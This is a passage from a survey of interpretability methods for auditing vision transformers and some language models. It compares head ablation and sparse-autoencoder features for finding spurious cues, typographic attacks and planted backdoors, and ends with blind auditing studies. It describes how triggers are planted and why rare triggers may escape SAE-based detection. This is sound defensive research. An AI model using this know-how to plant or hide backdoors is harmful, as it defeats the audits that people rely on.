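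On the MS COCO test images, the better version raised mean recall in caption-to-image search by 1.9 to 2.6 points, depending on model size. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 1 to 1.5 points after the researchers added 500 ImageNet examples to the search data. A Chinese CLIP model that searched for captions gained the most, at 11.1 points.

These results don't show that the suppressed heads carried spurious features. Good solutions typically suppressed 30% to 40% of the heads, which would be 43 to 58 of ViT-B's 144, and Lin and colleagues didn't need to identify what any of them represented. A rise in accuracy after removing a "location" head also doesn't prove that location was the problem, because these results show that removing other heads can raise accuracy too. Worst-group accuracy and a random-head control, as in the Waterbirds experiment, are better evidence.

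Selecting heads by performance also favours the kind of image used in the search. On ReCoS, a harder search benchmark, the genetic version raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of code, calculations and text for translation. Accuracy on the code pictures alone fell by 7.4 points. A user could not anticipate such a loss without a description of the removed heads.

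### Heads that read text

CLIP can read text in images, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. An attacker writes the name of a wrong class on an object or over a photograph, and CLIP classifies the image by that word. The word works much like a backdoor's trigger, except that the attacker doesn't have to alter the model. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this weakness to specific attention heads and removed them.

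They began by training linear classifiers on the CLS token after each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the model. By the last layer, the word classifier was over 99% accurate on every model they tested. The rises came after attention layers, while MLP layers tended to reduce accuracy, so they looked for the attention heads responsible.

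They placed text in the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image fell on it:

$$T_{\ell,h} = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t^{\ell,h}(x)}{\sum_{t} a_t^{\ell,h}(x)}$$

The sums over $t$ cover the patches of image $x$ but not the CLS token. Two rows of a 14 by 14 grid hold 14% of the patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would have a ratio of 0.14. Most heads in ViT-B showed no marked preference, but a few in the second half of the model scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

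Hufe and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, from the highest score down, and selected a head for removal only if removing it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had failed to help. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The defence sets these heads' contributions to the CLS token to zero.

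A further experiment supports the claim that these heads cause the errors. The heads appear to attend to the CLS token by default and shift attention to the image patches when an image contains text. The researchers set the share of attention on the CLS token to values from 0 to 1. The higher the share, the less often the written word determined the answer.

The table shows ViT-L's accuracy in per cent. The first three datasets contain photographs with real misleading text, and the last three contain ordinary images. Defense-Prefix is an earlier defence that learns an extra token for CLIP's text encoder.

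| Images | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40 | 62.20 | 71.00 |
| Disentangling | 50.56 | 82.78 | 60.56 |
| PAINT | 61.81 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.76 | 81.70 | 79.52 |
| Food-101 | 90.48 | 89.83 | 89.31 |
| Aircraft | 36.36 | 32.94 | 34.62 |

Head removal did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three attack sets and much worse on the third. Defense-Prefix had an advantage on ImageNet-100 because it had been trained on a version of those images. Across five model sizes, head removal raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text by 16.7 to 22.1 points, while lowering accuracy on the original images by at most 0.7 points. It didn't fully remove the effect of the text, since ViT-L still scored 72.2% with the added text and 79.5% without it.

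In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22%, and removing the text heads restored up to 19.3%. Accuracy on images without misleading text also improved on three of four datasets.

This defence needs the position of the misleading text only in the photographs used to score the heads, whereas Jiang and colleagues' defence needed it in each image. The heads could also serve as detectors. In ViT-B, the total attention that the highest-scoring head gave to patches separated images with and without added text with an AUC of 0.887. Although this head was found using artificial text, it also gave high values for some ordinary ImageNet pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags that could themselves be spurious cues.

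Hufe and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because text attacks can't be optimised with gradients, but an attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep those that work. The defence also protects only the CLS token. The removed heads can still write text information to the patch tokens, which models such as LLaVA also read.

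### ViTs without a text encoder

Most image classifiers don't share a space with text, so there is nothing to compare their heads with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, first automated the decomposition, so that it works on designs such as Swin and MaxViT, whose layers differ from a plain ViT's. They then trained a linear map $f_i$ for each component's contribution $c_i$ so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the same image. The training minimises

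$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\|f_i^{\top} f_i - I\right\|_F$$

The first term aligns the sum with CLIP. The second penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others, because uneven stretching could make a minor feature of a head look like its main one.

Researchers should treat the mapped labels with caution. DeiT has a trained classifier for ImageNet, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could label its components directly with ImageNet classes and compare those labels with the ones obtained through CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten labels matched exactly, and only 8% did when they used one map for all components. Exact matching is a strict test, since two different labels can mean nearly the same thing, but a researcher who relied on a single label would often get a different one with the other method.

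Features were also less neatly divided among components than in CLIP. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers from last to first, CLIP and DINOv2 quickly lost all their ImageNet accuracy. The models trained on ImageNet, including DeiT and Swin, reached zero only after more than half their layers were removed, which suggests that many layers carry the same information. The researchers therefore ranked all components by how closely their contributions followed the whole image vector on a chosen feature, instead of giving each component one role. They described "location", for instance, with seven words such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh".

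On a cleaned version of Waterbirds, they mean-ablated the ten components in each model that ranked high for location and low for birds.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average over groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
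| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |

Worst-group accuracy improved in every model, so the approach isn't limited to CLIP. The gain was largest in CLIP, which had the most room to improve, and smaller in Swin and MaxViT, where ten components are a smaller share of the total (134 in Swin and 156 in MaxViT). The method doesn't need group labels, but someone must name "location" as the feature to remove.

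### What direct contributions leave out

The decomposition counts only what each head adds directly to the final vector. Suppose an early head moves information about a lake into the CLS token, and a late head uses it to raise the "waterbird" score. If the early head adds 0.2 to the score directly and causes the late head to add another 0.9, the decomposition assigns 0.2 to the early head and 0.9 to the late one. Replacing the early head's direct contribution after the model has run changes the score by about 0.2, whereas disabling that head during the run could change it by 1.1.

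An MLP's total effect can be much larger than its direct effect. Removing the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy by about three points, but Jiang et al. did several times as much damage by silencing a handful of MLP neurons, because later layers depended on their output. Gandelsman et al. and Balasubramanian et al. both list considering only direct effects as a limitation of their work.

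AAT and the defence against text attacks intervene while the model runs, so later layers receive the changed tokens and the methods can capture some indirect effects. However, testing one head requires running the model again on a set of images, and 144 heads have far too many combinations to test them all. The direct decomposition gives every head's contribution from a single run per image.

### Looking for a backdoor's heads

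All five studies deal with cues that nobody planted, so they don't show whether these methods can locate a backdoor in a ViT. If the trigger is known, a researcher could start by running the same images with and without it and seeing which heads contribute more to the attacker's class when it is present. The score for text heads could also be adapted by replacing the text with the trigger.

Text labels are unlikely to help detect a backdoor if the trigger is unknown. TextSpan chooses sentences that describe how a head's output varies over a set of images. If none of the images contains the trigger, a head that responds to it won't show that response, and TextSpan will describe whatever else the head does. The pool of candidate sentences would also need one that describes the trigger, and general image descriptions are unlikely to mention a white square in the bottom corner or a slight warp.

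LTC's comparison of right and wrong answers looks more adaptable, since it starts from the model's errors. An operator with some suspicious images, all misclassified as the same class, could check which heads rank highest for them but not for genuine members of that class. This would probably work only if most of the images contained the trigger.

The head with the largest contribution might not be one that the attacker changed. Some triggers, such as warps, reach the CLS token early, so a late head may only pass on what an earlier one collected. If the attacker trains only the final linear layer, as in Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, no head changes at all, but a search would still find heads that carry the trigger's information to that layer. Removing them might stop the attack, but it would also disable heads that worked normally before the poisoning and leave the altered classifier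 in place.

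## Looking for triggers and shortcuts among sparse features

An attention head can carry several kinds of information, so removing one may delete more than the cue an auditor is targeting. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides activations into much finer parts, each ideally representing one concept. Researchers have used SAEs to weaken known spurious features in ViTs, with good results in some tests but poor ones on Waterbirds. No one appears to have published a test of an SAE on a backdoored ViT, and nothing in clean images would lead an SAE trained on them to learn a separate feature for a trigger.

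### Why one neuron mixes several concepts

Each token in ViT-B/16 is a vector of 768 numbers, but the model has to represent far more than 768 colours, textures, object parts and objects. It can do this by giving each pattern its own direction instead of its own coordinate. The directions overlap, which causes little confusion as long as only a few patterns appear in each patch. But a single neuron (here, one coordinate of the vector) then responds to several patterns, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

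Suppose a model represents three patterns with two coordinates: blue as (1, 0), ripples as (0, 1) and water as (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate is high for both a blue car and a lake, so an auditor who looks only at that coordinate can't tell whether the model has detected blue or water.

An SAE tries to recover the three directions from many examples of the vectors. It has an encoder, which turns a token's vector $z$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. In the standard form given in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the two steps are

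$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $n_j$ that feature $j$ adds to the vector. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours having few active features over reconstructing the input exactly.

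In the example, the SAE could describe the vector (3, 4) as 3 units of blue and 4 of ripples, or as 5 units of water. Both rebuild it exactly. The sparsity penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first description and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours "water".

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a common variant called a TopK SAE, which doesn't need the second term because it keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the residual stream of CLIP's ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features for 768 coordinates. In their SAEs with the $\lambda$ penalty, a patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word token in the language model GPT-2. An auditor could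 therefore have hundreds of features to examine for a single patch.

Kim and colleagues tested whether SAE features are easier to understand than raw neurons. They showed raters the images that most activated each unit in a random mix of features and neurons, 640 per layer, without revealing which kind it was. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features as more interpretable in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to understand because they often represented abstract things, such as the gap between two objects.

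A feature can look meaningful even if the model doesn't use it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without ground truth, nobody can verify whether an SAE's features are genuine or artefacts of the reconstruction. An audit therefore has to remove a feature and test what happens.

### From a feature to an audit

The encoder works on one token at a time, so an auditor can compute a feature's activation on every patch token and arrange the results as a map of the image. Unlike an attention map, this map shows where one particular pattern is active. A graffiti feature, for example, would be active on the painted side of a wagon but not on the wheels.

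Like other token maps, this map is weaker in later layers, where attention has already moved information between patches. It is also less useful when a feature is active all over the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images or tokens that activate such features most strongly may not explain them.

An audit with an SAE has four steps:

1. Train or obtain an SAE for the layers of interest. This takes a large set of images but no labels. Kim and colleagues needed 12 to 14 hours per model on one consumer graphics card.
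2. Choose a class and rank the features by their effect on its score. A fast estimate for feature $j$ is $\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_j}(f_j - \tilde{f}_j)$, where $s_c$ is the class score and $\tilde{f}_j$ is the feature's median activation over a dataset.
3. Look at the patches and images that activate the top features most, and decide what each feature represents.
4. Suppress a suspicious feature and measure what changes, both on images with the cue and on ordinary ones.

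To suppress feature $j$, the auditor can subtract its contribution from each token:

$$z' = z - f_j\, n_j$$

This leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the token with the SAE's own output would also delete that remainder, so any drop in accuracy could come from the SAE's errors.

The first step requires some care because an SAE downloaded from someone else can itself carry a backdoor. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed this on language models in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* by altering the decoder and leaving the encoder and the model unchanged.

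Many features have little influence on their own. Joseph and colleagues set 12,000 features near CLIP's output to a very high value, one at a time, and found 1,322 (11%) that strongly concentrated the model's answers on a few words. Features still gave much more control than neurons. In samples of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, features could steer CLIP towards about 550 of 5,000 vocabulary words and neurons towards about 50.

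Kim and colleagues extended the second step backwards through the network. They start in the last layer they analyse, with the features that most affect the class score. They then find the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and continue back to the first layer. This gives a circuit, a small diagram of which features affect which. For one picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature depended on three earlier features, for a container, a wheel and graffiti.

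They checked the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by measuring how much of the normal class score each circuit could reproduce on its own. Averaged over circuit sizes, circuits of SAE features in a standard ViT reproduced 94.1%, compared with 61.4% for circuits of raw neurons and 30.2% for random features. SAE feature circuits reproduced less in DINOv2 (85.1%) and CLIP (82.3%). Gradients are noisy in ViTs, and without a correction for this, the standard ViT's feature circuits reproduced 74.2%.

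### Removing one feature per class

The graffiti in the freight car circuit is a spurious feature, and Kim and colleagues tested whether removing such features helps. They took seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had found to have spurious cues. For each class, they built a circuit with three features per layer from a single image that showed the cue, then picked out the cue's feature by hand and removed it. They list the removed features as a bird feeder for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas, a water jet for fireboats, a label for hard discs, houses or a river for gondolas, and a tennis court or player for rackets.

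Kim and colleagues measured success with the AUC for distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures that show only the cue. For freight cars, the AUC is the probability that a picture of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a picture of graffiti without a freight car. The table gives the mean AUC over the classes. SpuFix is an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, and they treat it as an upper bound.

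| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ViT | 84.9 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 84.8 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. Although the feature came from a single image, it evidently represents the cue across the class. This is the best evidence that an SAE can isolate a shortcut in an ordinary ViT classifier, which has no text encoder to supply labels.

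The accuracy column is weaker evidence than it seems. A loss of 0.1 points is about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the seven classes together have only 350. The edit could have noticeably reduced accuracy in those classes, for example on koalas pictured in eucalyptus trees, without showing up in the average. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare their edit with the removal of random features, only with the unchanged model and SpuFix.

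Kim and colleagues made the auditor's task much easier by choosing classes that they knew had a spurious cue and starting from a picture that contained it. They report that the critical feature appeared in the circuit every time, which is encouraging because the algorithm that built the circuit wasn't given the cue. But the test doesn't show how often a person would flag a harmless feature in a class without a spurious cue.

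### Removing features chosen with labels

Joseph and colleagues chose features with labelled data instead of by eye. They split the training images into those with the spurious cue, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar{A}}$, and selected every feature whose average activation was higher on the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F = \left\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \right\}$$

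They then set these features to zero in one layer at a time. A lower $\tau$ removes more features, so they tried many values on validation images and kept the best. A strict rule required a value that worked well for both overall and worst-group accuracy, while a relaxed rule prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

They tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, the model had to recognise gender and the cue was blond hair, the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' task. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on test images for the best layer and SAE. The last two columns show the best control results under the relaxed rule.

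| Dataset | Unchanged | Strict rule | Relaxed rule | Neurons removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78 | 81.11 | 86.67 | 80.56 | 78.89 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 24.61 | 36.60 | 22.43 | 22.59 |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The worst-group figures for CelebA are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images. If so, the strict rule added six correct answers and the relaxed rule added 16. Joseph and colleagues report the best of up to five SAEs in each of 12 layers, and a search that wide can produce small gains by chance. But the same search over random features added at most two correct answers, so the gain under the relaxed rule is probably real. Overall accuracy also rose under that rule, from 92.78% to 94.72%.

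On Waterbirds, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy in only five of the 12 layers. The best result was 24.61%, with an overall accuracy of 68.99%, almost the same as the unchanged model's 68.81%. The main results table mistakenly gives the overall accuracy as 71.95%, a figure from a different SAE, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

Even the relaxed result leaves worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Gandelsman and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues brought it to about 60% by removing attention heads from ViT-B/16, but that model started with much higher accuracy, so the comparison isn't direct. One possible reason for the weak result is that CLIP tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background, as ViT-H appeared to do, and removing background features can't correct that.

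The best layer under the relaxed rule also differed: it was layer 5 for backgrounds and layer 9 for blond hair. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as water are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, and localised cues such as hair in later ones. An auditor who examined only the last layers could therefore miss diffuse cues.

The method did much better against misleading text. To choose features, Joseph and colleagues compared activations on images with and without added words, then added features whose directions resembled those already selected. Removing 495 of the 49,152 features from the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The table shows per cent accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is the learned text token that Hufe and colleagues also used for comparison.

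| Images | No defence | Defense-Prefix | SAE features removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| PAINT | 63 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Disentangling | 54 | 83 | 79 | 88 |

On its own, SAE suppression beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. Its 25-point gain on the Disentangling photographs is much larger than the 10 points that Hufe and colleagues gained by removing attention heads, although they tested a different model. Selecting the features required only artificial text, not photographs of real attacks, but it also required knowing in advance that text was the problem.

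### TrojAI's test on a language model

Misleading text resembles a trigger, but an attacker's trigger is normally unknown and absent from clean images. One team in the TrojAI programme looked for features linked to a planted backdoor, though in a language model. As Reese and colleagues describe the hypothesis, if an SAE has learned a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should change the set of active features considerably in a compromised model and only slightly in a clean one.

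The team took two RoBERTa models that answer questions about a text, one clean and one compromised. When the word "playfully" appeared in the text, the compromised model gave that word as its answer. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of the 12 layers. Many features looked sensible, with separate ones for quantities, past time and music.

They then collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained the equally common word "talkative" as a false trigger, and a random sample. To keep differences in subject matter from affecting the result, they recorded active features only on neutral words, such as years and city names. They measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, sets of 40 and 50 features that share 30 have an overlap of 30/60 = 0.5.

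In several layers, the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages was lower in the compromised model than in the clean one. But it was also lower when the team compared only harmless passages, so the trigger couldn't be the cause. The team concluded that they had found no evidence of a backdoor feature but hadn't ruled one out.

The design made a positive result hard to get. The team looked only at words other than "playfully", so they could not have seen a feature respond to that word itself. They also examined only one pair of models, so ordinary differences between two training runs could easily have hidden a small effect.

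Another TrojAI experiment, on different language models, found a strong signal with a much simpler tool, a linear probe. Given inputs labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, the probe used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, much like the trigger direction in ViTs. In the best layer, its AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993, so the backdoors in those models were easy to find with labels. The SAE team likewise recommends using knowledge of the backdoor when training the SAE, but an auditor usually doesn't have that knowledge.

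No one seems to have tested this on ViTs, even inconclusively. In their work on ViT backdoors, Karayalçin and colleagues discuss SAE studies of vision models, but those studies examined curve detectors and adversarial examples in InceptionV1, a convolutional network.

### Why a rare trigger may have no feature

Training gives an SAE a feature only if the feature lowers the loss. Suppose a trigger shifts a token by a distance $t$ in a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature of its own, the trigger adds $t^2$ to the squared error. With one, the cost is $(t - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest when $f = t - \lambda/2$. If a share $p$ of the training tokens contains the trigger, the average saving is

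$$p\left(t - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

On clean images $p$ is zero, so the saving is zero no matter how strongly the trigger affects the model. Collecting more clean images or adding features to the SAE doesn't change this.

With poisoned images in the training set, $p$ is positive but may be tiny. If 0.05% of images have a trigger in one patch, only one token in about 394,000 contains it directly. Ignoring $\lambda$, the trigger would have to shift that token about 63 times as far as a pattern found in 1% of tokens for a feature to be equally useful for both. With 10% of images poisoned, it would have to shift the token about 4 times as far. These figures apply to the early layers, before attention spreads the trigger's effect to other tokens, including the CLS token. If an SAE were trained only on CLS tokens from later layers, the effect would appear in the token from every triggered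 image, making it 197 times as common in the training data as the trigger is among all tokens in the early layers.

A trigger without its own feature can still show up as reconstruction error or as a familiar feature in an unexpected place. Suppose an SAE with the earlier dictionary of blue, ripples and water keeps only the most active feature, and a patch of blue sky has the vector (2, 0). If the trigger adds (0, −1), the SAE still outputs 2 units of blue, and the trigger appears only as a reconstruction error of length 1. If it adds (0, 3), the vector becomes (2, 3), and the SAE outputs 3.6 units of water with an error of only 0.2. The auditor would then see the water feature active on a patch of sky.

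A dictionary of 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions probably contains something close to most triggers, so the second outcome may be common. In late layers, the closest features could well be those of the attacker's class, since the trigger directions that Karayalçin and colleagues computed contained part of that class. An auditor would then find "dog" features active in a picture of a frog, but could already have learned that from the model's wrong answer.

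The patch grid also complicates the search. Kim and colleagues found an early feature that detects L-shaped corners when they line up with the grid but not when they are split across patches. Similarly, a trigger sticker aligned with the grid could activate one early feature, but the same sticker moved by half a patch might activate several features more weakly.

### Training on poisoned data

An auditor who has the poisoned training set can train the SAE on it, and a trigger's rarity alone needn't prevent the SAE from learning a feature for it. Kim and colleagues found a late feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples, a class that makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet's training images. A trigger in 0.05% of images is only somewhat rarer, but a sticker may cover just one patch, while an apple usually covers many. Their loss also includes a term that trains idle features to predict what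 the others failed to reconstruct, which might help the SAE learn a feature for a rare pattern.

The auditor would still have to recognise the feature among tens of thousands. If the trigger is a visible sticker and the poisoned images are mislabelled, the images that activate the feature most would be frogs, trucks and ships that share a small square and the label "dog", which should be easy to notice. If the labels are correct, the images would all show dogs, and only the square would be suspicious. If the trigger is WaNet's slight warp, the feature might be active on every patch, and the auditor would see nothing unusual in the patches.

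Training an SAE on images closer to the problem doesn't guarantee better features either. When Joseph and colleagues trained an SAE on Waterbirds, its best worst-group accuracy under the relaxed rule was 30.22%, compared with 30.84% for the same kind of SAE trained on ImageNet. On language models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that adding triggered examples to the SAE's training data produced features that detect a known trigger almost perfectly, but that how well a feature detected the trigger was a poor guide to whether it controlled the behaviour.

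An auditor who has a clean version of the model could narrow the search by comparing the two. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) selects the features whose activations differ most between a clean and a backdoored language model, but it measures this difference on prompts that contain the trigger.

Researchers could use the *BackdoorBench* models, whose triggers are known, to check whether any SAE feature matches the trigger direction and whether removing that feature lowers the attack success rate. They could train one SAE on clean images and another on the poisoned set.

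### Reconstruction error as a warning

An auditor could also flag images containing tokens with unusually large SAE reconstruction errors. If an SAE trained on clean images has no feature for the trigger, it may reconstruct triggered tokens poorly. The auditor would not need to know the trigger, but would need a triggered image to test.

The signal has to stand out from the considerable errors on ordinary images. Kim and colleagues accepted SAEs that left up to 15% of a token's squared length unexplained. If the dictionary captured none of a trigger's effect, a shift of 20% of the token's length would add $0.2^2$, or 4%, raising the unexplained share from 15% to 19%. Doubling the 15% would take a shift of 39% of the token's length. The TopK SAEs with $k$ = 64 that Joseph and colleagues trained on ImageNet left 17% to 32% of the variance unexplained, so the same trigger would be even harder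 to notice. If existing features could reconstruct the trigger's effect, it would add almost nothing to the error.

The errors also contain information that clean models use. Kim and colleagues had to include error terms in their circuits, and some of these terms contributed noticeably to later features. A large error can therefore come from a rare but harmless pattern, so unusual photographs would probably cause many false alarms.

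DeDe, which Huang and colleagues compared with BackdoorIDS, uses a similar idea but reconstructs images instead of activations. It missed almost half the triggered images on CLIP's ViT-B/32. An SAE's reconstruction errors might separate triggered images from clean ones better, because a faint trigger can have a large effect on the model's activations. Kim and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues reported their ViT SAEs' errors on ordinary images, so their results don't test this.

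## Do these methods find flaws the auditor was not told about?

In most experiments, the researchers knew the trigger or spurious cue beforehand. Blind tests, which withhold that knowledge, have had less encouraging results. When people didn't know which cue to look for, heatmaps and similar explanations didn't lead them to reject faulty models. Tools that generate pictures or descriptions of a possible trigger did better, especially with a clean model for comparison. The blind tests date from 2022 to 2024 and used convolutional networks. Newer research has traced backdoors in language models to attention heads and sparse features, but most of it also starts from a known trigger.

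### Explanations for people who don't know the cue

Suppose a knee X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. An auditor who suspects this can choose images that contain the tag and check whether a heatmap highlights it. Without that suspicion, the auditor may look only at images that have no tag to highlight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model spurious if adding the cue to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and normal if every cue had this effect on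 fewer than 10%.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. The first is heatmaps made from gradients, for which it used four methods. The second is TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The third is influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

The table gives heatmap results for the dog classifier and the tag. The scores measure visual similarity, from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

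| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model with normal model, both on untagged images | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

A highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it, despite the apparent success in the top row. The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as clearly in a model that ignored it, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more clearly in that model. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, at 0.65 against 0.56 for the plain gradient. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

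The bottom row represents an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue in this situation. The scores alone are ambiguous. By the study's guide, a similarity of 0.4 is weak, so the two models' maps did differ. But two normal models might differ as much, and a difference on untagged images doesn't indicate that a tag is the cause.

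The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median answers, and half of it covers people whom the researchers had warned about possible spurious cues.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
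|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were more cautious about spurious models than people who saw none, but their median rating was 3, which is neutral. Those who saw influence functions were as cautious about normal models as about spurious ones. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model, and TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought to supply.

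*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation. However, a score can reflect differences that a person would overlook or misread, so the user study is more direct evidence about human auditors.

### Generating the trigger

A heatmap can only highlight what is already in the image. Feature synthesis instead searches for a pattern that makes the model predict a chosen class, so the auditor doesn't need an image that contains the trigger.

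In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four had a patch as the trigger, such as a smiley emoji, and worked on 92% to 98% of images. Four responded to a style applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and worked on 82% to 100%. The other four responded to ordinary objects and worked on only 31% to 43%. To plant one of these, the researchers took photographs that already contained a fork and changed their label to "cicada", leaving the images unaltered.

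The first test ran 16 heatmap methods on images that contained the patch triggers, which is more help than an auditor would normally have. Most struggled to match the trigger's outline better than a simple edge detector did.

They then tested nine synthesis tools, two of them new. Each tool produced ten pictures for each trigger, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools, bringing the total to 1,000. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time. People who saw all the tools' pictures did best overall, but the margin wasn't statistically significant. No tool revealed the style triggers.

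Pictures that strongly activated inner neurons linked to the target class were less useful than pictures that activated the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because many neurons jointly represent a trigger and the pictures also show features unrelated to it.

The researchers did not tell the tools what the trigger was, but they gave every tool the target class. For triggers that worked on only one source class, they also used images of that class. An auditor without this information would have to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes and decide which of the resulting pictures looked suspicious, without eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that a planted trigger is strongly tied to its class, so it may be much easier to find than an ordinary flaw.

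### The competition with four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a follow-up competition with two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% record on the same multiple-choice test, and a new image generator called RFLA-Gen2 did so. The second was to identify four secret triggers by any means, without a list of options. Entrants knew the target classes, and the triggers were ordinary objects that worked on 18% to 40% of images. The column headings give each trigger and its target class.

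| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
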